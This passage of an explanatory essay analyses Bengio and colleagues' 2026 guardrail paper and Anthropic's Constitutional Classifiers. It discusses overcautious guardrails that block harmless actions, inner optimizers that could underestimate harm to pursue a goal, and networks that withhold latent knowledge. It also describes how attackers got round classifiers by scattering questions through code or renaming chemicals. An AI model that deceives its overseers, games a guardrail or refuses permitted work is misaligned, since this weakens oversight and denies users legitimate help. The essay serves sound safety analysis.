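The proof is just this averaging, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem is simple algebra if one assumes C_bad exists. Its usefulness depends on how large the two factors are. If training could raise the dangerous share 250,000-fold, the bound in this example would be 1. The theorem also covers each training step separately, so if developers save 100 versions of the network, the probability that at least one is dangerous could be up to 100 times the bound.

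### Are dangerous forecasters rare?

The argument for a small R_shell is geometric. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argues that forecasters with goals of their own occupy an exponentially small part of the space of all forecasters. One can picture a forecaster's errors as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each question. Forecasters in the same band have arrows of about the same length that point in different directions. A dangerous forecaster's arrow points largely along the few dimensions that matter for H.

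If every direction is equally likely, and m of the d dimensions matter for H, those dimensions contain on average a share m/d of the arrow's squared length. For any larger share v, the probability that they contain at least v is at most

exp(−(d/2) × D), where D = v ln(v/r) + (1 − v) ln((1 − v)/(1 − r)) and r = m/d.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 dimensions matter, and a forecaster is dangerous if those 10 contain at least a tenth of the squared length. On average they contain 1%, and the probability that they contain 10% or more is below 10⁻³¹. A real forecaster could answer vastly more than 1,000 questions, so the probability could be far smaller.

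But the errors of real networks don't point in all directions equally. If they varied along only 20 directions, and 10 of those mattered for H, the average share would be 50%, and about 99.9% of forecasters would have a share of at least 10%. Bengio and colleagues say their estimate can collapse in this way if harmful errors line up with the directions in which most forecasters of a given band lie. They assume this doesn't happen. That assumption is the weakest part of the geometric argument.

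One wrong assumption can easily cause thousands of wrong estimates. In the earlier mental-health example, a guardrail had to approve 10,000 harmful chatbot turns, which would be almost impossible if its errors were independent. But a forecaster that rates flattery as harmless might approve all 10,000. If 1% of the forecasters in a band made this assumption, at least 1% of them would be dangerous. Neural networks are useful because what they learn from one case carries over to others, but their mistakes carry over too. An assumption that affects so many estimates is also easier to detect in training because it conflicts with more of the data, but only if the data contain enough evidence of how flattery affects people over several months.

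Bengio and colleagues suggest that a network whose estimates all start near 50% at the beginning of training is biased away from danger, because a dangerous forecaster has to give harms a low probability. This is true if the guardrail compares the probability of harm with a fixed limit. But the 2026 guardrail compares the risk of releasing an answer with the risk of abstaining. If the forecaster gives 50% in both cases, the difference is zero, so with any θ above zero the guardrail releases every answer. Nearly every untrained forecaster would then be dangerous when used with a chatbot that does serious harm if unchecked, so R_shell would be close to 1 and the bound would be useless.

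A more detailed theorem in the paper's appendix avoids this by bounding each band separately, so bands that training has left behind no longer matter. Designers could also have the guardrail refuse anything with a high absolute probability of harm, but it would then refuse nearly everything in situations that are already dangerous.

### Does training favour them?

The reason to expect a small C_bad is that consequence-invariant training never rewards a forecaster for causing H, so it does not directly distinguish dangerous forecasters from others with the same error. It might still favour the dangerous ones by accident, if they share some property that affects training, such as the size of the corrections made to the network.

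The appendix puts the pieces together. After training, the dangerous share of a band is at most

exp(K + I + ln N − S).

K measures how well the properties that training responds to can single out dangerous forecasters, and I measures how far the random starting values favour them. N is the number of different error patterns that could lead to H, and S is the rarity from the geometric argument. With the invented values K = 10, I = 2, ln N = 20 and S = 72, the bound is e⁻⁴⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. If K is 60 and the other values stay the same, the bound is greater than 1. Bengio and colleagues expect K to depend on the fairly small number of coordinated errors that H requires rather than on the vast number of possible questions, but they have not proved this.

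Training could plausibly favour dangerous forecasters by accident. As the previous section showed, a network that underestimates a rare danger a hundredfold receives a very small penalty. A forecaster that treats all rare harms as negligible may therefore be easy for training to find and have a low training error. It would make the same mistake on many requests, even though it has no goal and nobody rewarded it for causing harm. Giving harm questions a minimum weight in training counteracts this, but nobody knows how large the weight must be.

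Bengio and colleagues report no measurement of either factor and say that they have not yet established a small R_shell for any specific scenario. They suggest testing the claim that dangerous forecasters are rare by training many forecasters independently and searching for dangerous ones with similar training errors. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none would be much weaker evidence. By the rule of three, 300 harmless forecasters show only that the share of dangerous ones is below 1%, assuming the researchers would have recognised a dangerous one. Researchers also cannot estimate R_shell just by generating random networks, since a random network would practically never be as accurate as a trained one. Bengio and colleagues instead suggest borrowing methods that physicists use to sample rare states.

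Researchers could test C_bad more directly by checking whether they can predict which forecasters are dangerous from the properties that training responds to. They would need a harmless stand-in for H, such as approving a certain kind of faulty patch in a simulation. Accurate predictions would suggest that training can concentrate on dangerous forecasters.

The paper also gives another argument for readers who don't accept the claim about C_bad. As computing power grows, the forecaster should approach the ideal posterior. So if a guardrail using the ideal posterior stays within the limit for the whole run, one using the trained forecaster will too, given enough computing power. This argument needs neither factor, but it doesn't show how much computing power is enough.

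### When somebody else does the coordinating

Bengio and colleagues exclude adversarial requests from the theorem, which matters a great deal for a guardrail. The theorem is optimistic because scattered errors rarely form a harmful pattern by chance, but someone outside the model can search for errors and assemble such a pattern. Suppose a forecaster wrongly approves one harmful request in 1,000, at random, and a harmful plan needs ten wrong approvals. An attacker who tries each step once succeeds with probability 10⁻³⁰, while one who makes 5,000 independent attempts at each step succeeds about 93% of the time. The forecaster is the same in both cases, and it may not be dangerous by the paper's definition if the ideal posterior assigns a low probability to such a search.

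An AI agent can do this kind of search even when no one intends harm, as the patch example showed. The restrictions on training apply to the forecaster, not to the agent it checks, and the paper leaves the safety of such agents to future work. It also leaves open what happens when several forecasters interact.

The theorem also doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or hazards that can't be inferred from the data. Someone could choose the training records so that even a perfect calculation would miss a particular danger. Bengio and colleagues require neutral data and a neutral prior but don't analyse such attacks.

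### A goal inside the network

LawZero presents the paper as a response to the danger that AI systems become goal-directed without anyone noticing. Removing rewards for consequences makes this less likely, but a network might still develop an inner optimizer, an internal process that searches for ways to reach some goal. Such a process could forecast accurately in almost all cases and underestimate harm only when that serves its goal.

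Bengio and colleagues argue that either an inner optimizer's plans would appear in the explanations that the Explainer proposes, where people could find them, or its estimates would have to be wrong in a consistent pattern, which the theorem treats as rare. The forecaster also keeps no memory between requests, so it can't track a plan's progress. This protection is limited, because the guardrail may include earlier requests in the context it gives the forecaster.

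Such a pattern can have a low training error, although the paper describes the error as high. If there are ten billion harm questions with equal weight and penalties between 0 and 1, getting 10,000 of them completely wrong adds at most a millionth to the average penalty. The argument then depends on the claim that few low-error forecasters have this pattern. Like the belief about flattery, an inner optimizer is a single mechanism that could coordinate thousands of errors. The paper gives decent reasons to think an inner optimizer is unlikely, but it doesn't rule one out.

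### Eliciting latent knowledge

A network may contain information about a danger without including it in its answers. In 2021 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, described the problem of getting such information out and named it eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. Suppose a network predicts the hospital's log so well that its internal activity must reflect whether the records are intact. The hospital wants the network to report this. But people can reward only answers they can check, and in those cases "the records are intact" and "an engineer reading the log would think the records are intact" are both true or both false, so training rewards the network equally for reporting either one. The two claims differ when somebody has edited the log, which is when the hospital most needs to know whether the records are intact.

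The 2026 design offers a partial solution. The forecaster uses the same language for facts people observed and facts it has to infer, so people can ask whether the records are intact instead of what an engineer would say. The Explainer also puts the facts behind an estimate into words, though Bengio and colleagues concede that information the network can't express in words could stay hidden. They argue that their guarantee doesn't need a full solution, because hidden information is dangerous only if it leads to a coordinated pattern of wrong estimates. The argument therefore depends again on R_shell and C_bad.

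In his talk, Bengio argues that such a system may withhold knowledge but won't lie, so people can trust it when it is confident. This is more reassuring for a scientist, who can check the answer, than for a guardrail, whose users can't tell a missing warning from a safe request. If one patch in 1,000 destroys records, and the network's information about this particular patch doesn't reach its answer, the answer may be 0.1% and the hospital will install the patch. The proof that overconfident answers become rare is of limited help here because it assumes that the forecaster approaches the ideal posterior on nearly all the questions people ask in use, and the claim that the system won't lie depends on the same assumption.

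### Criticism of the non-agentic design

Critics have also questioned whether a forecaster can stay free of agency and still be useful. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post about the 2025 proposal, points out that a system asked how to cure cancer might answer with a plan that includes building an AI agent. This concern is serious for a system that answers open questions, but much less so for a guardrail that returns only a probability. The post also warns that training on human text could bring back malicious characters for the system to imitate. Recording who wrote each text is meant to prevent this, but nobody has shown that it works in a large model.

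The post's strongest objection is that a system can't learn what causes what from observation alone, without causal assumptions or actions of its own. A commenter replied that some assumptions are easy to come by, for example, that causes come before their effects and that people usually describe causes correctly. The author answered that the resulting system would index human knowledge rather than do science. Such an index would be good enough for many guardrail decisions, because people have already tested which medicines are poisonous and which software faults destroy data. It would be least reliable for new kinds of action by AI agents, whose effects nobody has tested.

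In another criticism of the proposal, Raymond D doubts that calling a system non-agentic means very much. A model that rates chess moves is only a classifier, but it becomes a chess player once somebody plays the moves it rates highest. The 2026 paper concedes that a system built around the forecaster can be an agent even if the forecaster isn't. The same thing happens when an agent ranks its options by the guardrail's risk estimates, because the guardrail's errors then influence what the agent does. Developers can reduce this influence by using the estimates only to veto actions and by not showing the agent the scores.

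## Choosing the threshold and the cost of caution

If a guardrail model estimates a 1% chance that the hospital's patch will destroy the patient records, somebody still has to decide whether that risk is too high. The answer depends on how bad the loss would be and on what the hospital gives up by refusing the patch.

### From costs to a threshold

Suppose losing the records would cost $10 million, and refusing a patch costs $2,000 in delay and engineers' time. Let L be the cost of the harm, c the cost of refusing, and p the probability of harm if the hospital installs the patch. Installing has an expected cost of p × L, so refusing is cheaper when

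p × L > c, or p > c/L.

The refusal threshold θ is therefore c/L, which is 0.02% here. By the same formula, a hospital that sets θ at 5% is acting as if losing all its records were only 20 times as bad as delaying one patch.

For catastrophes, the formula gives thresholds too low to use. If a mass poisoning counts as a loss of $10 billion and refusing a chemistry question costs ten cents, θ is one in 100 billion. No known method can tell whether the chance that a single answer leads to a poisoning is above or below that level. Designers have to pick a θ that their estimates are precise enough to measure against, and accept either more risk or more refusals than the costs justify.

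The formula also uses the average estimate rather than the risk bound, which can be far higher. The bound protects against errors in the average, but a designer who uses it and also lowers θ as a safety margin may be correcting for the same uncertainty twice. In the 2026 design, Bengio and colleagues provide the margin by lowering θ. They suggest that a later version could estimate the forecaster's error explicitly and lower θ further where the error is large.

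### Dividing a total allowance

A threshold for each request doesn't limit the total risk across requests. Suppose the hospital accepts at most a 0.5% chance of losing its records through this week's patches. The chance of any loss is at most the sum of the individual patches' risks, so the hospital can stay within its limit by keeping a running total of those risks at or below 0.5%, as long as each estimate accounts for what earlier patches have changed.

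Splitting the week's 0.5% risk budget equally among patches is simple but wasteful. Suppose there are three patches: an urgent security fix with a benefit of 100 and a risk of 0.4%, and two cosmetic changes, each with a benefit of 1 and a risk of 0.1%. Equal shares of 0.17% would block the security fix and let both cosmetic changes through. Ranking the patches by benefit per unit of risk is much better, because it admits the security fix and one cosmetic change. This is roughly the c/L rule, except that L is now the weight on risk that keeps the week's total at 0.5%.

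Real requests arrive one at a time. If the guardrail uses the allowance as they come, a busy Monday can exhaust it, and the guardrail will then refuse a request for an urgent fix on Friday. An attacker could cause this deliberately by sending many borderline requests. If each release can use at most a tenth of what remains, the allowance never runs out, but after 50 releases that each use the full tenth, only about 0.5% is left. If the allowance resets with each conversation, users can get a new one by opening another conversation. Bengio and colleagues list fixed thresholds, running budgets, resets and changing schedules as options, and leave the choice to future work.

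The limit for the whole run is also a value judgement. With a stricter (lower) limit, more forecasters count as dangerous, so the bound on the probability of training one may get worse.

### Absolute risk or added risk

The 2026 rule withholds an answer when releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by θ or more compared with abstaining. The table compares this rule, with θ set to 1 nat, against a 1% limit on the risk after release and a limit of one percentage point on the risk that release adds.

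| Risk if withheld | Risk if released | Change in log-odds | Limit on absolute risk | Limit on added risk | Limit on log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.01% | +2.30 | Release | Release | Withhold |
| 20% | 35% | +0.77 | Withhold | Withhold | Release |
| 30% | 10% | −1.35 | Withhold | Release | Release |

The bottom row could be a patch that closes a security hole. A limit on absolute risk blocks the patch even though it makes the hospital safer. The other two rules correctly allow it but give different results for the other rows. The log-odds rule withholds an answer that adds 0.009 percentage points of risk and releases one that adds 15 points, about 1,700 times as much.

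Fixed losses lead to a limit on added risk, not to the log-odds rule. If the risk of harm is p₀ without the patch and p₁ with it, the expected loss is p₁ × L from installing and p₀ × L + c from refusing, where L is the loss if harm occurs and c is the loss from going without the patch. The hospital should therefore refuse when p₁ − p₀ is greater than c/L.

The log-odds rule still has advantages. When harm is rare, the gap in log-odds is almost exactly the logarithm of p₁/p₀, so an error that scales both forecasts by the same factor cancels. If the forecaster puts both risks at a tenth of their true values, the gap hardly changes, while the estimate of added risk is ten times too low. The rule's strictness about rare harms also suits most of the catastrophes the 2026 paper addresses. A designer could keep these advantages by withholding any answer that exceeds either the log-odds limit or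 the limit on added risk.

Small increases in risk can add up under the log-odds rule, because the guardrail measures each release against a baseline that includes the earlier ones. If the risk starts at 0.001%, a threshold of 1 nat would allow ten releases that each add 0.9 nats. Together they multiply the odds by about 8,100 and raise the risk to 7.5%, so the design needs a separate limit for the whole run.

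The rule also fails when the risk under abstention is zero, as it is when H is "somebody dies of poisoning by a person who used this answer". Any risk from answering is then an infinite rise in log-odds. Bengio and colleagues avoid infinities by restricting every probability to the range from ε to 1 − ε, where ε is a small number. But if ε is one in a million and θ is 1, the guardrail withholds this answer whenever its risk reaches about 2.7 in a million. ε then acts as an absolute threshold, so it needs to be chosen as carefully as θ.

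### When refusing does harm

Suppose a parent whose toddler has swallowed some heart pills asks a chatbot how many are dangerous. The forecaster estimates a 2% risk of death if the parent gets no reply and 0.5% if the chatbot answers. If H is defined as "somebody dies of poisoning", answering lowers the risk, so the guardrail releases the answer under the 2026 rule. But the guardrail may refuse if H includes only deaths caused by people who used the answer, because a death after a refusal wouldn't count. To take the harm of refusing into account, the definition of H must include harm that a refusal can cause.

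The comparison also depends on what the system does when it abstains. A fixed message telling the parent to call an ambulance or a poison centre might reduce the risk to 0.3%, which is better than either silence or the answer. Designers should choose this default response first, then compare the risk of every answer with the risk of the default.

Agents make this harder, because stopping isn't always safe. If an agent stops halfway through moving records to a new server, neither machine may hold a complete copy. The safe default might then be to finish the move or to restore the old copy. The guardrail should probably allow the first step only if the agent can safely back out after any later step. Bengio and colleagues don't say how to find the conservative default an agent needs.

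### The exploding machine

The 2024 experiment shows how much reward an agent can lose to caution even when refusing is harmless. In each game, the agent chooses among ten arms, like the levers of a slot machine. Each arm has ten yes-or-no features, drawn at random and visible to the agent. A hidden string of ten zeros and ones determines which features earn a reward. An arm's average reward is the number of such features it has, and individual rewards vary around that average with a standard deviation of 1. Because the same string applies to every arm, the agent can learn something about the others by pulling one.

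The agent starts with equal weight on all 1,024 possible strings and updates the weights by Bayes' rule after each payout. It chooses arms at random but favors profitable ones, so it is about 2.7 times as likely to choose an arm that it expects to pay two points more than another. The machine explodes if a payout exceeds about 4.1, the expected payout of the best arm on a random machine. Pulling an arm that pays 2 on average therefore causes an explosion 1.7% of the time, compared with 13% for an arm that averages 3 and 45% for one that averages 4. A game ends after 25 moves, after an explosion, or when the guardrail rejects every arm.

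Bengio and colleagues compared four guardrails over 10,000 games, with several values of θ up to 10%. One guardrail uses the true risk, which would be unavailable in practice. Another uses the average estimate, and the other two use the theorems for independent and dependent data, respectively.

| Figure compared with θ | Explosions | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| True risk | Almost none at low θ, many at 10% | Generally higher than with the average estimate |
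| Average estimate | None at low θ, many at higher θ | Generally lower than with the true risk |
| Hypothesis with the largest product of posterior and risk | Few | Low |
| Highest risk in the plausible set, α near 0 | Few | Low |
| Highest risk in the plausible set, α near 1 | Many | Rises with the extra risk, then falls at θ = 10% as games end early |

With α in the middle of its range, the cautious search over the plausible set did about as well as the average estimate in this game. Sometimes it had more explosions and less reward, and sometimes the reverse. However, no agent was searching for the guardrail's mistakes, and caution should help most when one is.

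A small α is so restrictive because of the rules of the game. Before the first move, every string is equally plausible, including one under which all of an arm's features add to the reward. With θ at 1% and an explosion limit of 4.1, a guardrail that accounts for every string can allow only arms with at most one feature. About 90% of games have no such arm and would end before the first move. Raising θ to 10% allows arms with two features, but 57% of games would still end before the first move.

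The earlier figure of a 93% chance of an explosion assumed a 10% risk on every move. With the limit at 4.1, the riskiest arm that the cheating guardrail allows at θ = 10% has a risk of only 1.7%, but pulling it 25 times still gives a 35% chance of an explosion.

Since each string has a prior of 1/1,024, the theorem guarantees the bound only with probability 1 − 1,024α, or about 90% when α is 0.0001. Once α reaches 0.001, this figure is negative, so the theorem guarantees nothing. At α = 0.1, the plausible set initially contains ten strings picked arbitrarily from 1,024 equally likely ones, so there is a 99% chance that the true string isn't among them.

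In a further 10,000 games, Bengio and colleagues let an agent pull arms at random, with no guardrail and no explosions, and recorded how often the bound was above the true risk. For larger α, the bound exceeded it far more often than the theorem requires. But for arms with a true risk of 50%, a large α usually gave a bound that was too low. The high overall rate came from the less dangerous arms, where an underestimate would have mattered less.

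### Hypotheses that condemn harmless actions

Real guardrails would face a kind of overcaution that the game largely leaves out. Some simple hypotheses predict harm from harmless actions and still fit all the data, however much there is. For example, "Patches written by an AI agent destroy the records" fits every log from the years when only people wrote patches. If this hypothesis passes the plausibility cut, the guardrail blocks the agent's patches, which prevents anyone from collecting the evidence that would refute the hypothesis.

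Bengio and colleagues leave open whether one can limit how much this hampers an agent. They suggest having a mentor demonstrate harmless behaviour, an idea they take from a 2020 paper by Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter, *Pessimism about unknown unknowns inspires conservatism*. At the hospital, the mentor could be an engineer who reads the agent's patches and installs those she trusts. If the pessimistic hypothesis has a weight of 2% and predicts a 90% chance of losing the records, one harmless installation cuts its weight to about 0.2%, which is low enough for the guardrail to drop the hypothesis when α is 1%.

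Milder hypotheses take longer to refute. If the hypothesis predicts only a 5% chance of loss, 14 harmless installations bring it below a 1% cutoff, but a 0.01% cutoff requires 104. The need for help can still fade quickly when the data are informative, as in the restaurant experiment.

A mentor needs information that the guardrail lacks, since she is taking risks that it would have blocked. Her demonstrations also can't rule out that patches are harmless only while an engineer is watching. For the worst harms, such as those from nerve-agent instructions, she may have nothing safe to demonstrate.

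### What deployed classifiers achieve

Developers set the thresholds of current guard classifiers differently, and Anthropic has published the most detail about its own. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained one classifier to check requests and another to check answers as the model writes them. They generated the training examples from written rules about what to allow. Their first version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. In more than 3,000 estimated hours of attempts, no red-teamer submitted a method that got all ten test questions about weapons answered in even half the detail an unguarded model gives.

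For a later version, aimed at chemical weapons, Sharma and colleagues set limits on unnecessary refusals and then chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. For example, the classifiers could raise the refusal rate on a set of ordinary multi-turn conversations by at most 0.5 percentage points. The success rate of jailbreak attempts fell from 86% to under 5%. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points on real conversations, or about 19 in a sample of 5,000, and computation rose by 23.7%. This method sets an explicit limit on unnecessary refusals but leaves open how much risk the company accepts to stay within it.

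Attackers then found ways around the classifiers. Some scattered a forbidden question through computer code, and others had the model replace the names of chemicals with harmless words. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) responded in *Constitutional Classifiers++* with a classifier that evaluates the answer together with the question. To save computation, they added a lightweight probe that monitors the guarded model's internal activity and passes only suspicious exchanges to the classifier. They counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if it got more than five of eight test questions answered in at least half the detail that an unguarded model gives.

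| System | Added computation (previous generation = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Question and answer read together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The new system's clearest improvement is that it uses less computation. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design that reviews how AI companies screen traffic, cites an Anthropic estimate that the system adds about 1% to computing costs. Cunningham and colleagues contrast its refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but the drop is smaller in their own comparison, where the previous generation's rate was 0.073%. The 0.05% includes any requests that the system was right to refuse.

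The evidence for better protection is weak. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The test questions and the rewards for red-teamers also changed between systems. However, nobody found a method that answered all eight questions at half the normal detail, which suggests that the attackers' best methods have become less complete and gives some support to the claim of better protection.

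The two-stage design works because checking a request a second time does much less harm than refusing it. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, roughly a hundred times as much as the system refused. The hospital could do the same with human reviewers. If a review costs $200 and is always correct, the hospital should review any patch with a risk above 0.002%, and refuse without a review only when the risk is above 90%. A slow forecaster like the one Bengio and colleagues propose could also serve as the second stage, but harmful requests that the first stage missed would never reach it.

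Other developers make similar compromises. *Exstill* reports that OpenAI uses small classifiers to decide what its slower safety model should assess, and sometimes runs that model in parallel with the answer to avoid delays, so a harmful answer may reach the user before the safety model finishes. Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) tracks false alarms and misses separately for short, long and multi-turn conversations. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an open guard model whose settings are also chosen by trading off false alarms against misses. Applications that use it can review or log a request instead of blocking it.

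### Why these rates are not bounds for one request

A 5% success rate for jailbreaks may mean that one kind in twenty works every time and the others never do. An attacker who finds the kind that works will keep using it, so their next request is almost certain to succeed. Likewise, one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts shows how hard it was for these red-teamers to find one, not how likely a dangerous request is to get through. Experts outside the reward programme did find methods that worked across the test questions on the two-stage system without the probe, though Cunningham and colleagues say this took substantial effort and automated tools.

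Average rates are more informative about harms that require many answers. Sharma and colleagues consider a weapons project with many steps, where an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer to each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers to all ten steps of a ten-step project is only 0.6%. But if a single jailbreak works for every step, the steps aren't independent, and the chance could be far higher. Both teams therefore concentrated on jailbreaks that work for nearly every question.

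The 2025 classifiers raised the refusal rate more for chemistry questions than for requests overall, and the 2026 probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. A chemistry student may therefore be refused far more often than the 0.05% average suggests.

The success rates also measure only how much forbidden detail a language model found in each answer, not the consequences of that detail. The classifiers' error rates don't cover failures in the surrounding software. During the 2025 tests, a bug let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.
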